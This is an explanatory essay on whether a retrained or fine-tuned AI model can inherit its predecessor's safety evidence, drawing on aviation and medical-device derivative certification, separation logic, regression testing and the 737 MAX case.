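# Locality of change: can a retrained AI model inherit its predecessor's safety evidence?

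## What is derivative certification, and how is a neural network updated?

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a product meets stated requirements. Derivative certification is the approval of a changed product based partly on evidence gathered for an earlier approved version, called the baseline. Evidence carry-over means using the baseline's test results, analyses or service history to support a claim about the new version. Aircraft manufacturers and medical-device firms have worked this way for decades, since many of their products are revisions of ones already on the market.

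Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same practical question. When they train a model further after it has passed its safety tests, perhaps to fix a fault or add a skill, someone must decide which of the old results still count. The developer could repeat every test after each update, or rely entirely on tests of a system that has since changed. A regulator who wants to keep only some of the old results needs a reason for choosing them. In engineering, the usual reason is that the change is local, meaning roughly that its effects stay within known parts of the product.

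To say that the old evidence no longer applies is a claim about what anyone is entitled to conclude, not about whether the product's behaviour has changed. A retrained model might behave exactly as before in every case that matters, while its developer has no valid grounds for saying so.

### What an approval rests on

Under US aviation rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a manufacturer seeking a type certificate, the approval of a design, submits the design with the test reports and computations that show it complies with the requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the design and, after tests and inspections, makes its own finding. Service history, the record of how the product performs in use, accumulates later.

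Each piece of this evidence belongs to a particular version. The eCFR's *Inspection and tests* bars an applicant from altering an aircraft or part between showing that it conforms to the design and presenting it for an official test, unless the FAA authorises otherwise. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) defines the baseline as one unique design configuration. It does not use the model name, because manufacturers choose names for business reasons and a name does not reliably show how similar two aircraft are. For a neural network, the counterpart of a configuration would be one exact set of trained numbers together with the software that runs it.

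Developers often organise their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2023) gives the example of a component that classifies objects. Its safety case estimates risk from the harm a misclassification would cause and how often the system encounters the object. The component's accuracy in tests was 0.87, and the system is assumed to encounter the object once every 10 hours. If that accuracy holds for the object in question, the component misclassifies it about once every 77 hours. Updating the component puts only the accuracy figure in doubt, because that figure was measured on the earlier version, whereas the encounter rate depends on the operating environment.

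### Why regulators let old evidence stand

Until the early 1940s, anyone who changed an approved aircraft, for instance by installing an alternative engine, had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards then in force, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). This was not a great burden while the standards changed little. Once technology and standards began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor agency kept the requirement only for extensive changes. Under the system that followed, the applicant still had to show that the whole altered product complied, since a change can affect areas that nobody has modified, but did not have to repeat any proof that was still valid after the change.

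One motive for derivative certification is cost, and the FAA acknowledged that developing sophisticated new aircraft had become enormously expensive. Another is that a proven design, such as a wing that has flown for years without trouble, has a service record that a new design lacks. The FAA saw little sense in changing well-understood designs with an acceptable service record merely to meet newer standards, unless the standards addressed a defect in that design or the service record was not relevant to them. It added that applying later standards to unaffected areas could even reduce safety, because redesign brings unforeseen problems.

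That last argument is about which standards apply. A changed aircraft can inherit both older requirements and older evidence from its baseline, and much of the aviation debate concerns the requirements. For a retrained AI model, the evidence is the harder problem, because the requirements may not have changed between versions.

Service history can carry over as well. For twin-engine aircraft that fly far from any diversion airport, a manufacturer using the FAA's early-approval route must track and resolve problems for at least the world fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours. If the aircraft derives from an airframe and engine combination that already has this approval, the rules in the eCFR let the manufacturer track only problems in the changed systems, with the FAA's prior authorisation. If the engine type is new, the manufacturer must also track all problems with the engine installation.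 Limiting the tracking this way makes sense only if problems caused by the change will appear in the changed systems.

When a change is so extensive that most of the existing proof no longer applies, the FAA treats the result as a new product that needs a new type certificate. For less extensive changes, the agency restated the purpose of the changed-product rule in another notice, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013): the applicant should evaluate the change and its effect on the product without certifying the entire product again.

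Three main types of rules let a changed product reuse earlier safety evidence. For aircraft, the changed-product rule in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* requires the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects meet current standards. Exceptions include areas the FAA finds unaffected.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a route it describes in *Premarket Notification 510(k)*. The manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already lawfully on sale, which the FDA has explained as meaning that the new device is at least as safe and effective. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society says this route appeals to companies because they can rely more on the older device's safety record and less on new clinical evidence. When a manufacturer modifies its own device, the FDA's *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019)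 lets the manufacturer and the agency rely, where appropriate, on the agency's previous review.

The third family is functional safety, which covers electronic and software control systems whose malfunction could injure people, such as a car's brakes or a chemical plant's shutdown system. Its standards call for a change impact analysis, in which engineers work out which parts, functions and evidence a change affects before they decide what to verify again.

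### Weights and the training step

In all three families someone has to be able to describe what changed. For a neural network that description starts with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's outputs. A typical network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a grid of weights W, adds a further list of weights b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ:

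h = σ(Wx + b)

The result h goes to the next layer, and each number in h is the output of one unit. In an image classifier, the first layer's input x holds pixel values, and the last layer produces a score for each class of object. In a language model, the last layer produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

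Training sets them through many repetitions of one small procedure, the training step. The network processes a batch of examples. A formula, the loss L, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The training software then calculates, for every weight w, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. Finally the software moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

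new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, is a small number that the developer chooses. If η is 0.01, a weight of 0.400 with a gradient of 0.5 becomes 0.395. Practical training methods rescale these changes but follow the same pattern over thousands or millions of steps.

An engineer who redesigns a bracket chooses which part to change, and a drawing records what that part is for. A developer who trains a neural network chooses the examples, the loss and which weights may change, but the training algorithm calculates how much each weight changes, and no drawing records what each weight is for. An assessor who asks which part of the new version corresponds to a part of the old one could therefore be asking whether there is a weight in the same position or whether that weight does the same job.

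### How developers produce a new version

To retrain a network from scratch, the developer discards the old weights, starts again from fresh random values and trains the network again, usually on new or enlarged data. Picardi and colleagues describe this as the way most machine learning proceeds, though for the largest language models it is too expensive to do often. Every weight changes. If the layout of the network stays the same, each weight still has a counterpart in the same position, but the match means very little because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, rearranges the grid of numbers but leaves the network computing exactly the same function. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! such orderings, a number 2,568 digits long, and nothing makes training from two random starts arrive at the same one. The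 role of unit 17 in the old version may be filled by unit 803 in the new one, or by no single unit.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data or a new objective. It starts from the baseline's weights, so every weight in the new version corresponds to one in the old. In full fine-tuning, all the weights may change, though most usually change by small amounts. A developer can also freeze some layers and train only the rest. This is common in transfer learning, where a network trained for one purpose is the starting point for another. If the frozen layers come first, they compute exactly what they did before for any given input, but their output then passes through layers that have changed. In either case, the developer can subtract the old weights from the new to find exactly which weights changed and by how much, but this doesn't reveal what the changes do.

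Reinforcement learning supplies a different training signal. The network produces outputs of its own, and a person, a program or a second model scores them with a reward. In the simplest version, an output y to an input x with reward R moves the weights in proportion to

(R − r) · gradient of log p(y|x)

where r is the average reward and p(y|x) is the probability the network gave to that output. Outputs that beat the average become more likely and the others less so. As a way of updating an existing model, reinforcement learning resembles fine-tuning where the weights are concerned: any or all of them may move, and each keeps its counterpart in the old version. The difference for an assessor lies in the training material. A fine-tuning data set exists before training begins and someone can read it, whereas in reinforcement learning the network generates much of the material as it goes along.

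An adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. A widespread design adds to a large grid W the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, the adapter contains 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. The original weights stay unchanged, which anyone can confirm by comparing files, and removing the adapter restores the baseline. Of the methods described here, this one seems to most resemble adding a new part to an old machine. But the developer may instead carry out the addition once and store only W′, in which case every weight in the grid may differ from the baseline. Both forms compute the same function, apart from rounding. Since a count of altered weights would show a small addition in the first case and a full replacement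 in the second, it is a poor measure of how much the network's behaviour has changed.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer runs both on the same inputs and adjusts the student to reduce the difference between their outputs, commonly measured as the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible outputs, where p is the teacher's probability for each output and q is the student's. The teacher's weights do not change. The student is usually smaller and may have a different number of layers, so it may share no weights with the teacher, and there may be no matching positions at which to compare their weights. Some developers start the student from a selection of the teacher's layers, so some of its weights begin as copies. Otherwise, the two are connected only by how closely their outputs agree on the inputs the developer used, and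 the teacher can serve as a baseline only for comparing behaviour.

### What retraining does to a safety case

The York group developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that builds a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages, from defining the component's safety role through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment. In their later paper, Picardi and colleagues consider what happens when a developer retrains a component already in service. They argue that retraining creates a new model and that the existing safety case may no longer be valid, because even a small change in the training data can affect the model unpredictably. Under current practice, the developer would therefore have to repeat all of AMLAS and write a new safety case. The group considers this disproportionate for many updates and proposes keeping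 parts of the case fixed while reassessing the others.

They also expect systems to be retrained routinely. Operation produces new data that could improve the model, its inputs drift away from those it learned from, and assumptions about its surroundings turn out to be wrong. A safety case can therefore fail even if the model hasn't changed. If the object in the York example starts to appear every 5 hours instead of every 10, the old risk estimate is out of date, and the developer may retrain the model to reduce its error rate. But the 0.87 accuracy figure came from the old weights, so retraining also removes evidence that the safety case relied on.

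Picardi and colleagues report no experiment in which a retrained component became less safe. Their conclusion that the old assurance has lapsed does not need one, because it concerns the evidence for safety. Measuring accuracy again is a reasonable remedy when the evidence comes from an automated test set, which is easy to rerun. It is harder to repeat months of supervised road trials or a specialist panel's search for faults, and a developer cannot rerun a service record. Carrying evidence over to the retrained model would therefore help most where the evidence takes longest to replace.

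## What does it mean to say that a change is local?

To justify keeping old safety evidence, calling a change local has to mean that we know where the change is, we know the limits of its effects, and we can separate evidence about what lies within those limits from evidence about what lies outside them. The everyday meanings of a local change, a minor one or one confined to a single part of a product, are not enough to justify keeping the evidence.

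A change can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. If a mechanic fits a new type of battery in a car, the change has a known place. Its effects have a known boundary only if the mechanic also knows which other parts of the car respond to the battery's voltage. Even if those are just the lights and the starter motor, the evidence may not divide along the same boundary. If the manufacturer's only record is a road test of the whole car, it contains no separate evidence about the brakes.

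For a neural network, comparing the old and new weights usually settles the first claim. The difficulty lies in the other two.

### A rule for keeping evidence

Engineers can make the idea exact with a dependency graph. They draw each component as a point and add an arrow from one component to another wherever a change in the first could alter what the second does. For a change C, the affected area A(C) consists of the changed components and everything reachable from them along the arrows. Each piece of evidence e also depends on certain components, D(e). The rule for reuse is then:

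keep e only if D(e) ∩ A(C) = ∅

In words, the two sets must have no component in common. If they share even one, someone has to review or replace the evidence.

An imaginary drug pump has six components. A sensor measures pressure in the tube and a filter smooths its readings. The filtered readings go to a controller, which sets the speed of a motor, and to an alarm, which sounds if the tube is blocked. A logger records what the controller and the alarm do. The manufacturer holds twelve pieces of safety evidence.

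| Evidence | Depends on | After a change to the logger | After a change to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor calibration | sensor | keep | keep |
| Sensor drift with temperature | sensor | keep | keep |
| Noise removal | filter | keep | review |
| Accuracy of filtered readings | sensor, filter | keep | review |
| Dose calculation | controller | keep | review |
| Delivered dose | controller, motor | keep | review |
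| Motor endurance | motor | keep | review |
| Alarm loudness | alarm | keep | review |
| Alarm delay after a blockage | sensor, filter, alarm | keep | review |
| Log capacity | logger | review | review |
| Match between log and dose commands | controller, logger | review | review |
| Trial of the complete pump | all six | review | review |

No arrow leaves the logger, so a change to it affects only the logger, and the manufacturer keeps nine pieces of evidence. A change to the filter affects the controller and the alarm, and through them the motor and the logger, so the manufacturer keeps only the two sensor tests.

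The rule is cautious. It puts the motor's endurance test in doubt even though nobody has touched the motor, because the new filter might lead the controller to run the motor harder than the test did. The engineers could keep the test if they showed that the controller never commands a speed outside the tested range. They would then be relying on that limit, so they would have to check that it still holds after the change.

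The result also depends on the graph being accurate. Suppose the logger and the controller share a processor, and the new logger sometimes takes so long to write a record that it delays the controller. The graph then needs an arrow from the logger to the controller. With that arrow, the affected area of a logger change also includes the controller and the motor, so the manufacturer keeps six pieces of evidence instead of nine.

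Now suppose the whole device is one neural network and the twelve pieces of evidence are test results. Each test passed an input through every layer, so each result depends on all the weights. Any update changes at least one weight, so the affected area overlaps with every D(e). The developer therefore keeps none of the evidence, even if the update changed only one weight.

There are small exceptions. If a unit outputs exactly zero for some input, the weights leading out of it didn't affect the result. But a change in an earlier layer could make the unit's output nonzero, and the obvious way to check is to run the input through the new network, which means repeating the test.

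The rule doesn't discard the entire safety case, however. It keeps the encounter rate in the York group's example, which doesn't depend on any of the weights. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI evaluation: developers can often reuse task definitions, reference standards and scoring procedures, but they need new evidence for claims about a model's outputs when the model changes materially. In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (2022), Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues built a partly automated tool that traces a change in the range of inputs to the data sets and performance requirements it affects, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector. A safety case for a network can thus have many separate parts, even if the network is a single point in the graph.

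### The frame rule

Computer scientists who prove programs correct have a precise version of the reuse rule. They need to know which facts about a computer's memory remain true after a command changes part of it. Separation logic handles this with the frame rule, which Peter O'Hearn proposed. His collaborator John Reynolds surveyed the logic in *Separation Logic* (2002).

In the notation of this logic, {p} c {q} means that if statement p is true before command c runs, then c never tries to use a memory cell that is not available to it, and q is true if c finishes. The expression p ∗ r means that the memory splits into two regions with no cell in common, with p true of one and r true of the other. The frame rule is:

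from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r}

As a side condition, c must not modify any variable that appears in r, because the ∗ separates memory cells but not the program's variables, which the logic treats as a separate store. The statement r can be anything already known about the rest of memory. It corresponds to the old evidence and does not have to appear in the proof about c.

An older rule used an ordinary "and" where the frame rule has ∗, and Reynolds gives an example in which it fails. The cell at address y contains 3, and a command writes 4 into the cell at address x. If x and y are two names for the same address, which programmers call aliasing, the cell at y now contains 4. The older rule still concludes that it contains 3, because the command never mentions y. Writing ∗ instead of "and" rules out aliasing, because it requires the cells at x and y to be different.

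The proof of the frame rule also relies on how the programming language handles memory. A command fails with an error if it needs a cell outside the region it has been given, so a command that runs without error in a small region will do the same thing in a larger memory and leave the extra cells alone. O'Hearn's later review article, also called *Separation Logic* (2019), traces the rule's name to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of describing what an action changes without listing everything it does not change.

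A developer could apply the frame rule to a network's stored weights. If training writes only to an adapter, every fact about the values of the original weights remains true. But a test result depends on the network's output, which depends on the adapter as well as the original weights. The frame rule provides no reason to keep that result, because it does not concern only the memory that training left unchanged.

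### When a tester can skip old tests

Regression testing checks that a change to software has not broken anything. It can account for half the cost of maintaining a program, so testers would like to rerun only some of the old tests. Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), call a selection method safe if it picks every existing test that could expose a fault in the new version.

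Their own method starts from a record of the route each test took through the old program. The software then follows the old and new programs in parallel from the start and compares their statements. Wherever it finds a difference, it selects all the tests that had reached that point. One of their examples is a procedure that averages the numbers in a file, with three tests: an empty file, a file that should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer adds a statement to the branch that handles errors and deletes one from the branch that handles valid numbers. The method selects the second and third tests but not the first, because an empty file reaches neither branch.

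Rothermel and Harrold prove that the method is safe if everything except the code is the same as in the original tests, the old version passed every test, and each test is still valid for the new version. Under these conditions, a test that executes the same statements in the same order in both versions cannot reveal a new fault. The guarantee covers only the existing tests, so testers must decide separately whether the new version needs more.

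Retraining a network can break the requirement to hold everything else constant. The code that runs the network may stay identical while only the file of weights changes. A tool that compared only the code would then select no tests, even though every output might have changed. Rothermel and Harrold discuss a related case in which a programmer changes a variable's declaration, such as its numerical precision, but none of the statements that use it. They suggest selecting the tests that reach any of those statements. If the weights count as variables of this sort, every test uses them and the tester must rerun the whole set.

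### How designers create boundaries

How far a change spreads through a system depends partly on how its designers divided it into modules. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. The first design had a module for each step of the work, such as reading the lines or sorting them. All the modules worked directly on the stored text, so storing the characters in a different format would mean changing every module. In the second design, a single module contained the details of storage and the others obtained characters by calling its functions, so a new format would mean changing only that module.

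Parnas called the principle behind the second design information hiding. Each module hides a design decision from the rest of the system behind an interface that reveals as little as possible about its inner workings. He added that the two designs might produce identical machine code. So the boundaries between modules exist in the descriptions that people use to understand and change the program. A trained network has no equivalent description. Its developer has the training data and the training code, but neither assigns particular functions to particular weights.

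Even in conventional software, a module boundary in the design may not hold in the running program. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) point out that it is hard to be sure no code outside a module holds the address of data inside it. Such code could change the data without calling the module's functions. To deal with this, they extended separation logic with proof rules for information hiding.

A related difficulty is that improving one learned model in a system of several may not improve the whole system. Improving a well-designed module should, but *Fixes That Fail* (2021) argues that learned models rarely behave like modules, because no explicit specification sets out what each one does. Other models may therefore depend on the improved one in ways that nobody wrote down.

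### Local, small, similar and reversible

A change can be large and still be local. Parnas wanted designers to be able to make "drastic changes to one module" without having to change the others, and the pump's manufacturer could rewrite the logger from scratch and still keep nine pieces of evidence. Even a small change, though, can affect everything. If a programmer adds a check at the start of the averaging procedure to confirm that there is a file to read, all three tests run the new code, so the tester must rerun them.

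Two versions are similar if they behave alike, whether or not the change between them is local. Replacing the pump's buzzer with a spoken warning would affect only the alarm and the logger, but the alarm would behave very differently. Conversely, reordering the units in a layer of a network changes numbers throughout the layer but not the network's behaviour. The old test results still hold after the reordering because the two versions can be proved equivalent, regardless of where the change is.

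A reversible change need not be local either. Removing an adapter restores the baseline exactly, but the adapter can affect any of the network's outputs while it is attached. The *Separation Logic* review describes an older example, the Schorr–Waite algorithm, which marks the items in a linked data structure. To save space, it reverses links during the search and restores them later. Each step alters only a small part of the structure, but other code that followed the links before they were restored could end up in the wrong place. Conversely, writing a new number into a single memory cell is a local change, but nobody can undo it without a copy of the old number. Being able to withdraw an update limits how long a fault can do harm, but it is not evidence that the updated version is safe.

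### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the case against inheriting a network's safety evidence runs as follows.

1. Engineers and regulators keep old evidence for the parts of a product that a change does not affect.
2. This is justified only if they know of a boundary that the effects of the change do not cross.
3. An update to a network's weights comes with no such boundary inside the network.
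4. The network's old test results therefore lose this justification.
5. Anyone who wants to make the same safety claim about the updated network needs new evidence, or a different justification for relying on the old.

The changed-product rules for aircraft put the first step into practice, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* applies it to AI. Reynolds supports the second step, as do Rothermel and Harrold, though their theorems establish only that a suitable boundary is sufficient. The aliasing example shows why a boundary is also necessary, since a command can make a seemingly unrelated fact false when nothing guarantees that the two are separate.

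*The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026) states the third premise most clearly. It uses the term "weight entanglement" for cases where changing one learned function may alter others because no separate set of weights implements it. The paper compares this to a motor in which every part contributes to every function, so a repair would mean retuning the whole machine with no guarantee that its other functions would still work. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) connects the problem to Parnas's principle, arguing that information hiding weakens when a network's responsibilities share one set of parameters. One possible consequence, given in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), is that fine-tuning a model for one task may change which requests it refuses.

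*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) repeats an older slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Taken literally, the slogan is probably false of many updates, and it is a stronger claim than the argument needs. The third premise requires only that nobody can say in advance which outputs will stay the same.

Several recent papers assert the fourth step in some form. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that evaluators test one specific version of a model and that their findings do not transfer to models derived from it. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers must reassess a verified property when later versions inherit or transform the changes behind it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is more guarded and treats each update as a possible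 change in risk. It suggests that one way to meet the fifth step is to make a safety claim that compares the new version with the old.

Picardi and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument, since their case for reassessing retrained components covers the last three steps. They acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partially assuring models that learn incrementally. But they do not start from a general condition for reusing evidence, which the second premise provides.

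None of the five steps states that the network's behaviour has changed. If the updated model would pass every test that the baseline passed, the developer can claim that score once someone has run the tests, but the claim then rests on new evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* similarly argues that a mismatch between the evidence and the system leaves a broad claim unsupported but does not imply that the system is unreliable. Finding that an update did no damage would therefore not refute the argument.

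### Three objections

Regulators arguably never relied on physical location to decide what a change affects. The aviation rules, for example, already cover unmodified areas that a change affects. This is a good objection to defining locality as a known place, but it does not undermine the second premise, because an assessor still needs grounds for classing a function as unaffected. If a network uses the same weights to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, the assessor cannot class pedestrian recognition as unaffected just because an update was meant to improve the handling of cyclists.

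Another reply is to treat the whole network as one component and draw the boundary around it. This limits the third premise, which concerns only the inside of the network. If the pump's filter were a neural network, retraining it would affect the evidence in the same way as any other change to the filter, and the two sensor tests would remain valid. More of the evidence might remain valid if a conventional program kept the network's output within fixed limits. But the old tests of the network would still be out of date. A chatbot's network produces most of the behaviour that a safety case is about, so little of the evidence would come from outside the boundary.

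Someone who accepts the argument up to the fourth step could still raise the objection from similarity, which offers a different justification for reusing the old evidence. If the new version behaves almost exactly like the old one, perhaps the old evidence should count for both, much as it does under the FDA's test of substantial equivalence. Some research on neural networks builds on this idea. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the observation that a network and its slightly modified successor behave similarly on most inputs. It uses the proof that the old network had some property to speed up the proof for the new one, but the computer still has to complete a proof about the new weights. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses certificates from earlier proofs to steer retraining, so that the new network is likely to keep the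 properties its developers had verified. A developer who needs certainty would still have to verify the new network.

Similarity may still be the most practical justification, but someone has to measure it on the new version, including on the cases that matter for safety. Two versions that agree on 99.9 per cent of 10,000 test inputs disagree on ten of them. If only 20 of the inputs involve a serious hazard, the versions could disagree on half of those 20.

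## How do aviation rules separate the changed parts of an aircraft from the rest?

An aircraft manufacturer may also argue from similarity to an earlier version, but two sections of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) limit that argument. Section 21.19 covers changes that need a new type certificate, and section 21.101 covers the standards that apply to other changes.

### From substantial to not significant

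Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, the FAA's 2016 guidance on both sections, sets out the process in eight steps. Applicants may use another method, but those who choose this one must follow all of it.

The applicant first identifies the baseline and lists the proposed changes and every area they affect, including areas where it plans to reuse data the FAA has already approved. It then checks whether the change is substantial, meaning so extensive that it requires an almost complete new investigation of the product's compliance. A substantial change needs a new type certificate, and the entire product must meet current standards.

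If the change is not substantial, the applicant can adopt the latest standards for the change and the areas it affects, with no further classification. An applicant who wants to use older standards must sort the changes into related groups. For example, a manufacturer might lengthen the fuselage to carry more passengers. The added weight may require more thrust, so the changes to fuselage, weight and thrust form one group. New flight-deck electronics installed at the same time would be a separate change, because the aircraft does not need them to carry more passengers.

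The applicant then proposes a classification for each group, significant or not significant, and the FAA makes the final decision. A group is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify the baseline no longer hold. Pressurising a previously unpressurised fuselage would invalidate such an assumption, as would operating a land-based aeroplane from water.

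| Finding | Test | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial change | Most of the existing proof does not apply to the changed product | The whole product meets current standards, under a new type certificate |
| Significant change | Configuration, construction or certification assumptions no longer hold | The change and the areas it affects meet current standards, with some exceptions |
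| Not significant change | None of the above | The change and the areas it affects meet standards at least as recent as the baseline's, if those are adequate |
| Unaffected area | The applicant justifies the claim that the change does not affect it | Nothing new |

The exceptions for a significant change cover affected areas where a later standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

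Whether a change is significant determines which edition of the standards applies. How much evidence the applicant can keep depends instead on the affected area, which under the circular includes any part of the aircraft that needs a new finding of compliance, whichever edition applies. A manufacturer making a change that is not significant may therefore keep an old standard but still have to prove again that the aircraft meets it.

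### Limiting the proof to affected areas

Section 21.101 used to require applicants to show that the "changed product" complied. The regulations define a product as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, so the rule, read literally, required a company that added a cargo door to show again that the whole aircraft complied. The FAA explained in 2012 that it had never intended this or applied the rule that way. It replaced the phrase with "change and areas affected by the change", and the new wording took effect in February 2013.

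A new cargo door, for example, may change the load on the frame or floor elsewhere in the aircraft. An applicant who installs more powerful engines may have to show again how slowly the pilot can fly and still keep control.

An affected area can contain parts that the change does not affect. If a manufacturer changes the fitting that holds a passenger seat, the FAA expects new proof that the seat's structure is strong enough, but not new proof about the fabric, because the fitting has no effect on it.

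Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, objected that under the new wording applicants might assess several changes one at a time and never consider their total effect on the aircraft. The FAA replied that Transport Canada had confused two issues. The amendment limited what an applicant had to prove, but applicants still had to judge significance for the product as a whole and consider all relevant earlier changes.

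### Tracing effects to parts nobody altered

The circular distinguishes physical effects, such as a new component or altered software, from functional effects, which include changes in performance, handling, crashworthiness and how quickly people can get out in an emergency. In one FAA example, an aircraft gains an extra fuel tank and a fuel-conditioning unit. The original tanks are physically unchanged, but the new parts change how fuel moves between tanks and how the aircraft measures the remaining fuel. The affected area therefore includes the original tanks and may include the whole fuel system.

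The FAA expects applicants to trace the effects of a change beyond the altered part, which in the dependency graph means following the arrows out of that part. This assumes that someone who knows the aircraft can find out where the effects go, and that the search will end. An area may keep its old approval only if the applicant gives the FAA an acceptable justification for calling it unaffected. The applicant carries the burden of proof, so it must treat an area as affected if it cannot trace the effects well enough to rule that area out.

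The tracing must also cover earlier changes. In the FAA's example, a manufacturer proposes a 5 per cent weight increase for an aircraft that has already had increases of 4 and 3 per cent. If the standards the aircraft had to meet were not upgraded as a result of those earlier increases, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 per cent. The count restarts whenever the manufacturer brings the standards for the affected area up to date. The rule dates from 2000, when the FAA was concerned that a series of small changes could produce an aircraft very different from the one it had originally approved.

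If a manufacturer keeps enlarging the affected area, the change eventually becomes substantial. To judge whether enough of the old proof still applies, the FAA asks whether the design models, methods and approaches behind it could still support a similarity argument. For instance, engineers with a validated model of how loads travel through a wing may be able to extend it to a slightly heavier aircraft and reuse much of the earlier work. If the old models and methods are no longer valid for the new design, the aircraft needs a new type certificate.

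Derivative certification in aviation has two safeguards for cases where tracing fails. The applicant bears the burden of proof for each area, and a new certificate is required when too little of the old proof remains valid. Both safeguards depend on the applicant and the FAA recognising that the tracing has failed.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a derivative of the 737 Next Generation (NG), which descends from an aircraft certified in 1967. The FAA approved the first MAX model in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 157.

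The MAX has larger and more powerful engines than the NG, mounted higher and further forward (FAA, 2020). In certain manoeuvres, particularly near a stall, the engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control software. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

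MCAS relied on one sensor to measure that angle. If the sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with an electric switch, but MCAS issued the command again about five seconds after they released the switch. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

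The FAA invited NASA and aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions to review how it had certified the flight control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product process. The reviewers found that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors, meaning how people actually behave when they operate the equipment.

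The angle sensor is an example of how an applicant could follow the process and still miss the danger. Boeing had not changed the sensor from the NG, and neither MCAS nor any other change affected it. Someone tracing effects outwards from MCAS would reach the stabiliser and then the pilots, but not the sensor, because the sensor sends information to MCAS but receives none from it. The reviewers therefore recommended that regulators examine the "areas affecting a change" as well as the areas a change affects.

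Under the reuse rule, a test of the sensor's accuracy on the NG was still good evidence about the sensor on the MAX, but the harm that a wrong reading could do had changed. Judging that harm requires considering every system that uses the reading, which on the MAX included MCAS. The rule would have flagged the old judgement for review only if someone had listed MCAS among the things that judgement depended on. An analyst who records all evidence about a sensor as depending only on the sensor will miss the need for review.

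Boeing also did not identify MCAS as subject to the regulation on equipment that flight crews use, and nobody designed human-factors tests for it. Boeing's analysis assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction, one second to recognise it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to be able to overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support those response times, and cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

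Evidence carry-over also failed within the MAX programme itself. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns and later modified it to act at low speeds too, which made it much more aggressive. The reviewers found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to match. They also found that the MCAS design relied on data and assumptions reused from an earlier aircraft configuration, without a detailed enough check that these suited the new aircraft as a whole.

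All this supports Transport Canada's concern about judging changes one at a time. Boeing's submissions presented each change separately with the areas it affected, and most of the risk analyses covered only individual subsystems. The 2012 amendment probably didn't cause this approach, because Boeing had applied for certification five months before the FAA published the amendment, and according to the FAA the new wording only described what applicants already did.

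The reviewers' main proposal was that engineers should assume a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, until they show otherwise. The reviewers believed section 21.101 had always been meant to work this way, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's statement that it had required proof of the whole product only by accident. The FAA already expects applicants to justify calling an area unaffected, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ over whether the search for affected areas starts with the altered part or, as the reviewers proposed, with the whole aircraft. The recommendations were a compilation of individual members' views, and the FAA had not required the members to agree.

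The FAA's response to the crashes suggests that starting from the whole aircraft makes a practical difference. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and stops while the pilot still has enough control to recover. The FAA also required a broader analysis of MCAS and the systems connected to it. That analysis found a very unlikely fault in the flight control computer, unrelated to the angle sensor, that would also have required the pilots to react in time. The FAA reported spending more than 60,000 hours on its own work.

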